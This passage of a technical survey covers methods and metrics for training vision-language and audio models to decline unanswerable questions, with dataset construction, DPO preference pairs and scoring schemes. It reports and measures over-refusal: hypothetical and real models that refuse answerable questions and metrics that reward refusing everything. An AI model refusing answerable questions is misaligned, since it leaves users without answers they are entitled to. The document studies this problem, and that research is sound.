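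False details in questions are a good target for training because models often accept them even when they can detect the error. In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, a model correctly replied that a video contained no cat, but named a breed when asked what breed the cat was.

The method's main weakness is that descriptions are incomplete. If the annotators recorded the cyclist but not a pedestrian in the background, replacing "cyclist" with "pedestrian" produces a question that the video can answer. Human reviewers removed such cases from the 300 test questions, 100 for each kind of change. Only GPT-4 Turbo filtered the 30,000 training questions. It rejected ungrammatical descriptions and changes that barely altered the meaning, but it had only the text, so it couldn't detect things the annotators had left out.

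### Edited images

Another method edits the image to remove the evidence needed to answer the question. For CertainlyUncertain, Chandu and colleagues used one program to find and mask the object that a question depends on, and another to fill the gap with plausible background. GPT-4V wrote a question that could be answered from the original image but not from the edited one. In the bridge photograph, the programs might erase the cyclist, and the question might be "What color is the cyclist's jacket?" The team produced about 30,000 samples this way and another 53,000 by editing images from GQA, a VQA dataset that already had questions.

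The same question appears with both the original and the edited image, once with an answer and once with "I don't know", so a model can't use its wording to tell which reply is right. But if every edited image is paired with "I don't know", the model could learn to detect the smudges that editing leaves behind. To break this link, Chandu and colleagues also tried erasing random objects, which leaves the question answerable. Performance changed little, so they left these controls out. This suggests that smudges were not the main cue, but the link remains in the training data.

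Editing also fails often. The masking program may pick the wrong object, or the cyclist's reflection may remain in the river. One author checked the 6,000 edited test samples and discarded about 1,200 as invalid. The training samples had no such check. If they have the same error rate, about one in five is wrong, because the question can still be answered from the edited image or could never be answered from the original.

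### Questions that people could not answer

Real users also ask unanswerable questions, and these avoid the artificial style of generated ones. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) introduced VizWiz, a dataset that pairs blind people's photographs with their own questions. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) separates questions that have no answer because the image is unrecognizable from those where the image is recognizable but doesn't contain the answer. If the question were about a plaque on a bridge, a blurred photograph of the bridge would be an example of the first kind, and a clear photograph that cuts off the plaque would be an example of the second.

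Poor image quality often makes VizWiz questions unanswerable, so a model trained on these photographs might learn to refuse whenever an image is blurred, without checking whether the answer is visible. Refusing is often sensible, but a blurred photograph can still show how many towers a bridge has.

VQAv2-IDK collects questions from VQAv2 that human annotators answered with "I don't know" or similar words. Annotators may answer this way because the image lacks the answer, or because they lack the knowledge or patience to find it. Wang and colleagues found that some of the questions were difficult but answerable, and kept only questions with more than one such answer. This removes questions that only one annotator failed to answer, but not questions like "Who designed the bridge?", which most annotators would lack the knowledge to answer.

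### Questions about sound

AQUA-Bench, from Kuan and Lee (2026), in *AQUA-Bench*, turns multiple-choice questions about sound into unanswerable ones in three ways:

- **Absent answer:** A dog barks, and the question asks which animal it is. The options are cat, bird, lion, frog and "None of the above".
- **Incompatible answer set:** The recording and question stay the same, but the options come from an unrelated category, such as emotions.
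- **Incompatible question:** A dog barks, and the question asks what color the dog is.

Kuan and Lee built these versions from recordings of animals, musical instruments and human sounds such as coughs, and from the broader MMAU benchmark. They made most of the changes with fixed rules, but used GPT-4o to write the incompatible questions for MMAU. They scored a model on an unanswerable version only if it had answered the original correctly, so that errors in recognizing the audio would not count as failures to abstain.

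On animal sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 96.4% of the original questions correctly. It recognized 83.6% of the incompatible answer sets and 86.5% of the incompatible questions, but only 20.5% of the cases with an absent answer. When Kuan and Lee told it to reason first about whether the question was answerable, the last figure rose to 59.1%.

Of the three versions, only the absent-answer one requires listening. The other two can be rejected from the text alone, because "happy" is not an animal and no recording reveals a dog's color. High scores on those two show that the model understood the text, but not that it compared the question with the sound.

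The format would also cause a problem in training data. As Kuan and Lee describe the procedure, they add "None of the above" only when they make a question unanswerable, so a model that chose it whenever it appeared would score 100% on the absent-answer version without using the audio.

### Testing for surface cues

He and Chen measured how well such shortcuts predict whether a question is answerable in three image benchmarks, MM-UPD, TUBench and UNK-VQA. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the question and any answer options without the image, or the image alone. They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether the full question was answerable. If a dataset has no surface cues, the classifier should do no better than guessing.

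| Benchmark and method | Accuracy from question only | Accuracy from image only |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, correct option removed | 99.8% | 57.4% |
| MM-UPD, unrelated options | 98.1% | 50.0% |
| MM-UPD, mismatched image | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| TUBench, blanked table cells | 50.0% | 99.7% |
| TUBench, geometry problems | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| UNK-VQA, all methods | 54.0% | 52.6% |

Guessing the more common label would give 57.4% in the first row and about 54% for UNK-VQA, so those figures show no useful cue. The other high figures come from how the data was built, because blanked cells are visible without the question, and removing an option or adding a stock phrase changes the text. AQUA-Bench's absent-answer and incompatible-answer versions closely resemble the MM-UPD methods in the top two rows. Mismatching leaves the questions unchanged, but the images can still reveal the label if they come from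 a different source.

The classifier shows that a cue is available, but a refusal-trained model may not use it. Still, training mixtures often make it easy to rely on such a cue. Yoon and colleagues combined their 30,000 unanswerable questions with 30,000 answerable ones from a different dataset, Video-ChatGPT. Zhu, Duan and colleagues mixed their refusal pairs with ordinary pairs from another dataset, RLHF-V. In both cases, the model could learn to refuse questions written in one dataset's style. A high refusal rate on new questions from the same generator would not rule this out.

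Answerable training questions can also be flawed, because a model may get them right without the video or image. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, given ten tries without the video or image, found the right answer at least once for 74.5% of the video questions and 33.4% of the image questions in a large training set. This is a lenient measure, since ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time. Still, if neither answerable nor unanswerable questions require the video or image, training does little to teach the model to use it.

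He and Chen built their benchmark, VAD-R, by filtering out questions whose wording hinted at whether they could be answered. A model generated questions about unedited photographs, and a classifier that saw only the questions tried to predict which were answerable. They kept roughly the third on which it did worst, including 4,066 supposedly unanswerable questions. Another model then checked the unanswerable ones against the images, and only 926 passed. On the finished test set, the classifier scored 48.2% from the question and 47.6% from the image, no better than guessing.

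The low pass rate probably overstates how common errors are in generated questions generally. When a question has the wrong label, a classifier that judges it correctly from the wording is counted as wrong, so keeping the classifier's worst failures concentrates label errors, much as MoHoBench's filter does. This makes the check against the images essential. A human expert later confirmed 93 of 100 sampled test annotations, including answerable questions.

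Removing the cues does not guarantee that a model learns to judge answerability on other datasets. He and Chen trained a 3-billion-parameter model on VAD-R to decide whether a question was answerable before replying. It judged 87.3% of the VAD-R test questions correctly, but only 54.2% on TUBench and 55.4% on UNK-VQA, barely above guessing.

The evidence of transfer is slightly better for edited images. Chandu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-VL-Chat on general instruction data with and without CertainlyUncertain, which includes both edited images and questions written from captions. Adding it raised the score from 65.6 to 67.4 on VizWiz, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions from real users. The score on VQAv2, where nearly all questions are answerable, stayed at 77.3, and it would probably have fallen if the model had only become more likely to refuse.

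## Writing the correct, hallucinated and refused answers

The label determines which kind of answer a preference pair should favor, but DPO trains the model on the exact wording of both answers. Any difference between the chosen and rejected text can affect what the model learns, including differences in length and phrasing that have nothing to do with truth.

### Where the text comes from

The VQA dataset supplies a correct answer, but it is often shorter than the model's usual replies, such as "two" where the model would write "The bridge has two towers." If the model answered correctly during sampling, the builder can use that reply, which is already in the model's style. This doesn't work for the designer question, because the model never gives the right name. A third option is to have an expert, usually a stronger model, correct only the error in the trained model's reply.

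Sampling also yields wrong replies, and the simplest method picks one at random. Song and colleagues instead reject the model's most confident wrong reply, which aims the training at the error users would be most likely to see. Builders can also create an error by editing a correct answer, for example changing "two towers" to "three towers". This works even for questions the model always gets right, but it may train the model against a mistake it would never make.

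Song and colleagues use a template refusal such as "I don't know" in every pair. Zhu, Duan and colleagues collected more varied refusals for the preference data they built alongside MoHoBench. They sampled replies from four large models, including o1 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and used the refusals as chosen replies and the attempted answers as rejected ones. GPT-4o and o1 then polished the refusals. Because only the chosen replies were polished, a model trained on these pairs could learn to tell them from the rejected ones by the polish.

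He and Chen wanted refusals that state what is missing. They took VizWiz questions that at least seven of ten annotators had marked unanswerable, and had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model write a reason based on the photograph, followed by a refusal. The model also labeled whether the relevant detail was too small, hidden, outside the frame, illegible, absent, or not visual. For the question about the bank behind the photographer, the refusal would say that the bank is outside the frame.

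### Replies the model would produce itself

In reinforcement learning, a model's policy is its probabilities over outputs, and on-policy data is text sampled from the model in its current state. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, use a looser definition, in which a reply is on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold and off-policy otherwise. They argue that a model trained with DPO learns little from chosen replies that are off-policy.

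Their argument rests on the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$
D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}
$$

The sum runs over all possible replies $y$. If the trained model often gives a reply that the reference model almost never gives, the fraction for that reply is very large. As the reference model's probability for that reply approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit, and no finite reward can outweigh it.

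A related problem is that the loss falls and the updates shrink as an improbable reply gains probability relative to the reference model, often before the model has learned to produce that reply.

A short refusal is much easier to learn than a long off-policy text, as a calculation with $\beta = 0.1$ shows. Suppose the reference model gives "I don't know who designed it" a probability of one in a million and its most likely wrong name one in ten. To make the two equally likely, training must change their ratio by a factor of 100,000, which takes a margin of about 1.15. At that point the update weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.24, so learning is slower but still possible. Now suppose the pair is two 100-token descriptions of the bridge, and each token of the chosen one is on average a third as probable as its counterpart in the rejected one. The weight then falls below 0.0001 before the descriptions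 become equally likely.

Yang and colleagues apply their argument to three groups of earlier methods. POVID puts errors into correct text, so the rejected replies are off-policy. HA-DPO has an expert correct the model's replies, so the chosen ones are often off-policy. RLAIF-V samples both replies from the model, and another model judges which one has fewer errors. This keeps the pair on-policy, but both replies may contain the same hallucination.

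On AMBER, a benchmark in which models describe 1,004 images, the original LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 34.7% of its descriptions. The rate was 34.3% after training with POVID, 35.6% with HA-DPO and 16.2% with RLAIF-V. The ranking fits the argument, but the methods also differ in their images, questions and sources of feedback.

### The alignment step in OPA-DPO

To combine expert corrections with on-policy data, Yang and colleagues change the model before DPO begins. Their method, On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), has four steps:

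1. The model replies to a set of image prompts.
2. GPT-4V compares each reply with the image and a reference answer, scores every sentence from 1 to 4, and corrects errors with as few changes as possible.
3. SFT on the reference answers and the corrected replies makes both more probable. The resulting model becomes the new reference model.
4. DPO prefers the reference answer and the corrected reply to the original reply.

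The DPO stage also includes an anchor term, which discourages the model from making the chosen reply less probable. The corrections are not always reliable. The supplement to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* includes an example in which GPT-4V's feedback itself contains hallucinations.

The table shows the share of AMBER descriptions that contain a hallucination. The two LLaVA-1.5 models were trained on 4,800 samples, and the newer LLaVA-OneVision was trained on 2,400.

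| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% | 73.3% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 27.5% | 68.3% |
| SFT only (step 3) | 23.2% | 21.4% | 32.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% | 25.0% |

The combination works best for every model. If off-policy data holds DPO back, DPO should also reduce errors more after the SFT step than without it, but the evidence for this is mixed. For the 13B model, DPO reduced errors by 4.3 percentage points without the SFT step and by 8.6 after it. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reduced them by about 12 points either way. On Object HalBench, a second test of image descriptions, DPO reduced errors by more points without the SFT step than after it for both LLaVA-1.5 models, partly because there were more errors to remove. Much of the combination's benefit may come from SFT on corrected text.

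Yang and colleagues also used 200 heavily corrected replies to measure how far training moved the 7B model from the original. The average KL divergence per token was 0.039 after DPO alone and 0.371 after SFT followed by DPO. The DPO stage contributed little to the larger shift, since the final model was only 0.025 from the SFT model. This is consistent with their account, but the SFT stage also started with a learning rate 20 times higher, which would move the model further even without a KL constraint.

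As hallucinations decreased, descriptions became less detailed. The 7B model mentioned 47.9% of the objects in the images, down from 51.6%, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B mentioned 61.2%, down from 72.9%. In a few published examples, the fully trained model rejected false premises, such as when it was asked to describe a girl's outfit in a picture of a basketball. DPO without the alignment step generally did not fix such errors.

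### Length and style

On-policy pairs can still train the wrong behavior. If the correct descriptions in a dataset are usually shorter than the hallucinated ones, the model can lower the loss by writing less, without making better use of the image.

Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, built a dataset that limits such cues. They started with correct answers from LLaVA-1.5's training data and sorted them into ten kinds of task, such as counting, color and spatial relations. GPT-4o then changed only the words that mattered to the task. For example, "There are four planes visible in the image" became "There are six planes visible in the image." A list of recently used changes kept GPT-4o from repeating the same substitutions. The dataset, VaPR, has 30,000 pairs. Human reviewers checked 500 pairs and found that 97% met the criteria.

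Wadhawan and colleagues compared VaPR with four older datasets. Edit distance is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one reply into the other.

| Dataset | Average edit distance | Average difference in length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 |
| POVID | 30 | 16 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 |
| CSR | 97 | 27 |

VaPR does not entirely remove the length cue. Wadhawan and colleagues count the rejected reply as longer in 79% of its pairs, though by only one token on average. That share probably includes ties, since their two categories, longer and shorter, add up to 100%.

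DPO on VaPR raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores by about 7% on average across ten benchmarks. More than half of that gain came from two tests with open-ended answers. On NaturalBench, which uses matched images and questions to detect models that rely on guessing, the score rose from 12.7 to 14.5, compared with 13.1 for the model trained on POVID. On POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't there, the score fell slightly, from 85.9 to 85.4. The stronger Qwen2.5-VL models gained only 1.5% on average.

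SFT on the same correct answers lowered the 7B LLaVA model's score on all ten benchmarks. The improvement therefore came from the comparison with the edited replies, not from additional training on the correct answers.

When trained on POVID, the model soon ranked the chosen reply above the rejected one in every training pair, whereas with VaPR it improved gradually. Wadhawan and colleagues take the quick success as a sign that the model was using length and style. POVID's errors may also just be easier to spot, so the training curves are some evidence that the model relied on length and style, but not proof.

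The two replies in a pair can also be too similar. SIMA, another dataset, pairs the model's most probable reply with a randomly sampled one and has the same model judge them. About 20% of its pairs were duplicates, and the trained model ranked only about half of the pairs correctly. On-policy sampling of replies avoids unfamiliar text, but it doesn't guarantee that they differ in anything important.

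Yang and colleagues object to methods that insert errors because those errors don't come from the trained model. VaPR's don't either, but a small edit to a familiar sentence may still be fairly probable under the reference model, and so on-policy by their definition. The remaining weakness is that the inserted errors may not be the ones the model makes. If the model always mistakes a suspension bridge for a cable-stayed one, an edit that changes it to a drawbridge doesn't directly correct that mistake.

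### Template refusals

Wadhawan and colleagues compared answers with other answers, so applying their findings to refusals is an inference. A refusal template is an extreme case of a style difference, because the same sentence appears in thousands of pairs. The model can distinguish it from any answer without using the image or the question. Length may add to the difference, although not in Visual-Idk, where the reference answers are about as short as "I don't know".

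If the refusal template is the preferred answer in every pair, the model can fit all the pairs by making that one sentence more probable for every question. Visual-Idk prevents this by marking the template as preferred for unknown questions and rejected for known ones. Always favoring an answer over the template would be correct for only the 60% of questions labeled "known", so the model needs some way to tell the questions apart. It may still use their wording or subject rather than whether it can answer them.

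A stricter method keeps the question and the reply's wording the same and changes the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tests this with SFT rather than preference pairs. Each training question appears with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one of a different kind. The model must answer when given the right image and refuse when given any other.

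They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on several versions of the data and tested it on 500 questions with the same four kinds of image. One version omitted the blank and wrong images and instead paired the right image with other questions that couldn't be answered.

| Training data | Answered as if a blank or wrong image were the right one | Refused with the right image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% |
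| Right images only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Right images, plus unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| All four images, two refusal sentences | 6.1% | 22.2% |
| All four images, one refusal sentence | 5.5% | 24.4% |

Using separate refusal sentences for blank and wrong images gave nearly the same results as using one sentence for both. The choice of images mattered far more. Adding unanswerable questions reduced errors compared with training on right images only, but the model was still worse than before any training.

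The comparison favors the four-image data because the test used the same kinds of image as that data. The model trained on unanswerable questions had never seen a blank or wrong image paired with a refusal. Its poor result shows that learning to refuse one kind of unanswerable input doesn't reliably carry over to another. The four-image data also had a serious drawback, since the model trained on it refused more than a fifth of the questions when it had the right image.

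OPA-DPO uses a similar idea in its preference training. Besides comparing different replies, it compares a correct reply paired with the original image to the same reply paired with a copy in which 30% of the pixels are masked. Because the text is identical, differences in style can't explain the preference. Without this comparison, the 7B model's hallucination rate on AMBER rose from 11.6% to 15.4%, and the share of outputs that got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence rose from 0.6% to 15.7%. The comparison departs from DPO's derivation, which requires the same image on both sides.

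### Refusals that say what is missing

He and Chen compared short refusals with explained ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on four versions of the target replies. In the short versions, answers were brief and refusals were phrases like "I cannot answer". In the explained versions, answers were complete and refusals identified the missing evidence. Each format came with and without written reasoning before the reply. The test had 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions.

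| Target replies | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions refused | Right decision overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 98.0% | 28.0% | 63.0% |
| Short, after reasoning | 81.3% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Explained | 92.0% | 63.3% | 77.7% |
| Explained, after reasoning | 88.0% | 65.3% | 76.7% |

Without reasoning, explanations more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused, but it also answered slightly fewer of the answerable ones. Reasoning followed by a short reply worked just as well overall, with the last three rows differing by at most three questions out of 300. The benefit may come from training the model to write about the evidence, whether in the reply or before it. The explained versions also had longer answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the refusals' wording.

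A refusal template that ends in "because" doesn't ensure that the model gives a valid reason. He and Chen tested a method that uses a classifier to detect unanswerable questions and then starts the reply with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because", leaving the untrained model to complete the sentence. The method chose correctly between answering and refusing on 81.3% of questions, but only 26.0% of its replies contained a correct answer or a refusal with a valid reason. The original model, without the classifier, scored 30.0% on this second measure.

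*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trains a text-only model and rewards the explanation separately from the refusal. It first fine-tunes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then uses reinforcement learning. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies what is missing. The table shows how the model handled unanswerable test questions with parts of the training removed.

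| Version | Refused | Refused and identified what was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| No SFT | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No reinforcement learning | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| No reward for the explanation | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Full training | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The extra reward for explanations had a modest effect. Correct explanations rose by about five points, but the share of answerable questions that the model wrongly refused also rose, from 17.2% to 20.4%. SFT mattered much more. Without it, the model learned to say "I don't know" almost as often as the fully trained one, but it rarely explained why. Reinforcement learning can reward only the explanations that the model produces, and the original model almost never produced a correct one.

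DPO trains on pairs that are already written, so the model doesn't have to produce an explanation first. But a long explained refusal is probably much less likely under the reference model than a three-word template, so Yang and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to explained refusals. Preference data with explained refusals therefore probably needs a prior SFT stage more than template-based data does.

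## Measuring answers, refusals and errors together

Refusal training can reduce both wrong and correct answers while increasing refusals, so no single count shows whether it helped. Accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer. Since guesses are sometimes right, accuracy favors a model that never refuses. The refusal rate favors a model that refuses too often, since refusing everything gives a rate of 100%.

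An invented test of 100 questions about photographs shows how other measures handle this. The original model can answer 50 of them correctly, such as how many towers the bridge has. It lacks the knowledge to answer another 30, such as who designed the bridge. The remaining 20 are unanswerable, such as what stands on the bank behind the photographer. The original model always answers. The selective model is the same model after successful refusal training, and the silent model is the same model after training that made it refuse too often.

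| Questions | Original model | Selective model | Silent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 known | 46 correct, 4 wrong | 41 correct, 2 wrong, 7 refused | 50 refused |
| 30 unknown | 6 correct, 24 wrong | 4 correct, 8 wrong, 18 refused | 30 refused |
| 20 unanswerable | 20 wrong | 5 wrong, 15 refused | 20 refused |
| All 100 | 52 correct, 48 wrong | 45 correct, 15 wrong, 40 refused | 100 refused |

The original model ranks first by accuracy, with 52% against 45% and 0% for the other two models. The silent model ranks first by refusal rate, with 100% against 40% and 0%.

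Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, measured VQA models by coverage, the share of questions answered, and risk, the error rate among those answers. The original model has a coverage of 100% and a risk of 48%. The selective model has a coverage of 60% and a risk of 25%, since 15 of its 60 answers are wrong. The silent model answers nothing, so its coverage is 0% and its risk is undefined. These figures don't rank the models unless either coverage or risk is held fixed. At a fixed risk of 1%, for example, CLIP-ViL, which has 70% accuracy, could answer only 6.8% of questions when it used its own answer probabilities to decide when to abstain.

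### The trust score and the cost of a wrong answer

The trust score of Wang and colleagues averages their values of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so it equals accuracy minus the error rate. Accuracy, refusal rate and error rate add up to 1, which gives the equivalent form

$$
s_{\text{trust}} = 2 \cdot \text{accuracy} + \text{refusal rate} - 1
$$

The original model scores 0.04, the selective model 0.30 and the silent model 0.

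Earlier work on text-only models sorted the test questions into known and unknown before scoring. Wang and colleagues objected that these sets differ from model to model, which makes comparisons unfair. Calculating the trust score requires only a grade for each reply. The maximum score depends on the test, because refusing an unanswerable question earns 0. If the invented test had 20 such questions, a perfect model would score only 0.80.

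The trust score also fixes the cost of a wrong answer, called $c$ above, at 1. With any cost $\lambda$, the score for a whole test is

$$
S_\lambda = \text{accuracy} - \lambda \cdot \text{error rate}
$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives plain accuracy.

| Cost $\lambda$ | Original model | Selective model | Silent model | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0 | Original, selective, silent |
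| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0 | Original, selective, silent |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0 | Selective, original, silent |
| 2 | −0.44 | 0.15 | 0 | Selective, silent, original |
| 5 | −1.88 | −0.30 | 0 | Silent, selective, original |

The selective model gives 7 fewer correct answers and 33 fewer wrong ones than the original, so it scores higher when $\lambda$ exceeds 7/33, or about 0.21. Any model scores lower than one that always refuses when $\lambda$ exceeds the first model's ratio of correct to wrong answers, which is about 1.08 for the original model and 3 for the selective one. The original model might be the best of the three for a pub quiz. All three might be unusable for reading X-rays, though the one that always refuses would do the least harm.

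Whitehead and colleagues had already used this kind of score under the name Effective Reliability, with partial credit for answers that only some human annotators gave. They found the same reversal in real models. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, CLIP-ViL without any option to abstain scored 47.68 (on a scale where 100 is perfect), just ahead of 47.47 for Pythia, a weaker model that could abstain. With a penalty of 10, CLIP-ViL fell to −153.27 and Pythia scored 17.03. Whitehead and colleagues chose Pythia's abstention threshold separately for each penalty, so it answered 74% of questions at the lower penalty but only 30% at the higher one. A model trained on fixed refusal pairs has no such threshold to adjust unless its builder adds one.

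No value of $\lambda$ is right for every use. Readers can calculate the trust score for any $\lambda$ if they have both the accuracy and the refusal rate, but not from a single published trust score.

### Scores that depend on labels

Song and colleagues evaluate models on Visual-Idk with the Truthful rate. It adds the correct answers to all questions to the refusals of questions labeled unknown, then divides by the total number of questions:

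$$
T = \frac{N_{\text{correct}} + N_{\text{refused, unknown}}}{N}
$$

Visual-Idk has no questions designed to be unanswerable. The unanswerable questions in the invented test count as unknown because the original model never answers them correctly. With these labels, the original model scores 52%, the selective model 78% (45 correct answers and 33 refusals) and the silent model 50%. The silent model almost matches the original because it earns a point for every question labeled unknown. If each model has its own labels, refusing every question earns the highest score for the model that knows least.

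Because questions are labeled known or unknown before training, the Truthful rate can also reward over-refusal. If the model learns the answers to 10 unknown questions during training but still refuses them, each refusal earns a point. A correct answer to an unknown question scores the same as a refusal, and refusing a known question scores zero, the same as answering it wrongly. Both ties contradict the ranking behind the preference pairs.

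*Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score, decision utility, for methods that change how a model picks its tokens without retraining it. On Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, it labels a question for abstention only if the model doesn't rank the correct dish first and also fails in all ten independent attempts. Even this stricter rule rewards refusing every question. For InternVL3.5, 1,075 of the 2,424 questions carry the abstention label, so refusing everything would score 44.3%, higher than the 28.1% to 36.4% scored by six ways of combining an abstention instruction with the model's predictions.

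The abstention labels didn't stay accurate either. With the same weights, InternVL3.5 answered 8 of those 1,075 questions correctly using an earlier decoding method and 44 using one of the new methods. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report Effective Reliability, which doesn't use these labels.

Zhu, Duan and colleagues include only unanswerable questions in MoHoBench, which avoids the need for labels for individual models but makes the refusal rate their main measure. On the 20 unanswerable questions in the invented test, the silent model would score 100% and the selective model 75%. To catch empty refusals, they also rate the reason given for each refusal and the helpfulness of every reply, both from 1 to 10.

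The Balanced Performance Index combines the three measures. It rescales each one so that the worst model in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. A model's index is its lowest rescaled result, reduced further if its three results are uneven. The worst model on any one measure therefore gets an index of 0, however well it does on the others. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision-Instruct has the highest refusal rate of all 28 models but the lowest ratings for reasons and helpfulness, so its index is 0. Adding or removing a model can also change the index of every other model.

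### Comparing replies before and after training

Totals can hide how responses to individual questions changed. Suppose that, of the 52 questions the original model answered correctly, the selective model still answers 42 correctly, refuses 8 and gets 2 wrong. Of the 48 that the original model got wrong, it answers 3 correctly, refuses 32 and still gets 13 wrong.

Yoon and colleagues use such changes to define three scores for UVQA, their video dataset. Lower is better for the excessive-refusal score, and higher is better for the other two.

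| Score | Definition | Selective model | Silent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive refusal | Share of previously correct answers that became refusals | 8/52 = 0.15 | 52/52 = 1.00 |
| Permissiveness | Share of previously refused answerable questions that the model now answers | Undefined | Undefined |
| Discretion | Share of unanswerable questions previously answered that the model now refuses | 15/20 = 0.75 | 20/20 = 1.00 |

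Permissiveness is undefined here because the original model never refused anything. It could be measured if the selective model, which refuses 25 answerable questions, were trained further. Suppose the new version answers 10 of them, 4 correctly and 6 wrongly, and its other responses stay the same. Permissiveness is then 0.40, because it counts wrong answers as well as correct ones, but the trust score falls from 0.30 to 0.28.

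The other two scores also have gaps. Excessive refusal doesn't count correct answers that turned wrong, and discretion counts a refusal as a success even if the stated reason is false. Yoon and colleagues also average the three scores after subtracting excessive refusal from 1. An untrained model compared with itself gets an average of 0.33 because it has added no refusals. The silent model would also get 0.33 if its undefined permissiveness counted as 0. The average can be the same for no training and disastrous training, so the separate scores matter more.

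For audio models, Ma and colleagues wanted a measure that random refusals could not improve. They show that random refusals can raise an older reliability score, which Xu and colleagues had used for text. If a model is right half the time and then refuses a fifth of all questions at random, its reliability score rises from 50% to 56%. The trust score stays at 0 in this case, but random refusals raise it if it starts below zero. That increase reflects a real benefit to the user, who gets fewer wrong answers, but it doesn't show that the model can tell which answers are wrong.

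Their Reliability Gain Index (RGI) compares the share of correct answers lost with the share of wrong answers removed:

$$
\text{RGI} = \log_{10}\frac{\Delta_{\text{Hum}}}{\Delta_{\text{Con}}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{Con}} = \frac{N_c - N_{cc}}{N_c}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{Hum}} = \frac{N_w - N_{ww}}{N_w}
$$

Here $N_c$ and $N_w$ are the numbers of questions that the original model got right and wrong. $N_{cc}$ is the number the model got right both before and after the change, and $N_{ww}$ is the number it got wrong both times. $\Delta_{\text{Con}}$ is added conservativeness and $\Delta_{\text{Hum}}$ is added humbleness. Ma and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm, but their results fit base 10.

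For the selective model, $\Delta_{\text{Con}}$ is 10/52, or 0.19, and $\Delta_{\text{Hum}}$ is 35/48, or 0.73, which gives an RGI of 0.58. The silent model loses all its correct and wrong answers, so its RGI is 0, the same as for random refusal. The RGI is undefined when the original model is compared with itself, because both shares are 0.

The formula doesn't count refusals, however. A correct answer that turned wrong counts as added caution, and a wrong answer that turned correct counts as added humility. In the invented test this affects only 5 questions, but in Ma and colleagues' data it affects more than half of the changes. When they told Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct to say "IDK" if it didn't know the answer, their published totals imply these changes over 1,000 questions:

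| Original reply | Became a refusal | Switched between correct and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 556 correct | 56 | 75 |
| 444 wrong | 94 | 96 |

These counts assume that the published shares are percentages of all 1,000 questions, not of $N_c$ and $N_w$ as the formula requires. Using those denominators would make the totals inconsistent. The published RGI is 0.16, but the formula as written gives 0.26, and counting only refusals gives 0.32. The model's refusals were better targeted than the published RGI implies, but many of its answers also changed for reasons unrelated to caution.

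Because the RGI is a ratio, it also doesn't measure how much the model improved. A model that replaced 1 of the 52 correct answers and 4 of the 48 wrong ones with refusals would have an RGI of 0.64, higher than the selective model's 0.58, but would still give 44 wrong answers. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that the RGI could still be high when they weakened the effect of fine-tuning so much that the model rarely refused.

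### Grading by a language model

Every measure above requires sorting replies into correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. When there are thousands of free-form replies, another language model usually does the sorting. In MoHoBench, o3-mini identifies refusals from the text alone, as it did during filtering. GPT-4o rates the reasons and the helpfulness of the replies, including its own, because it is one of the 28 models in the benchmark.

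Zhu, Duan and colleagues compared this grading with human judgments on 105 images and their questions and found 91.43% agreement. Because most replies in MoHoBench are attempts to answer, a grader could often agree with people by chance. If the 91.43% figure holds for the refusal decision, and 21.3% of the sampled replies were refusals (the benchmark's average), then Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.74. That is close to the result for plain string matching in Wang and colleagues' check, and well below the result for their two-step method.

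Random grading errors also make measured refusal rates less extreme. If the grader misjudges 8.57% of refusals and the same share of answers, a model that refuses 10% of questions appears to refuse about 17%. Small differences between models on such a benchmark are therefore not very reliable.

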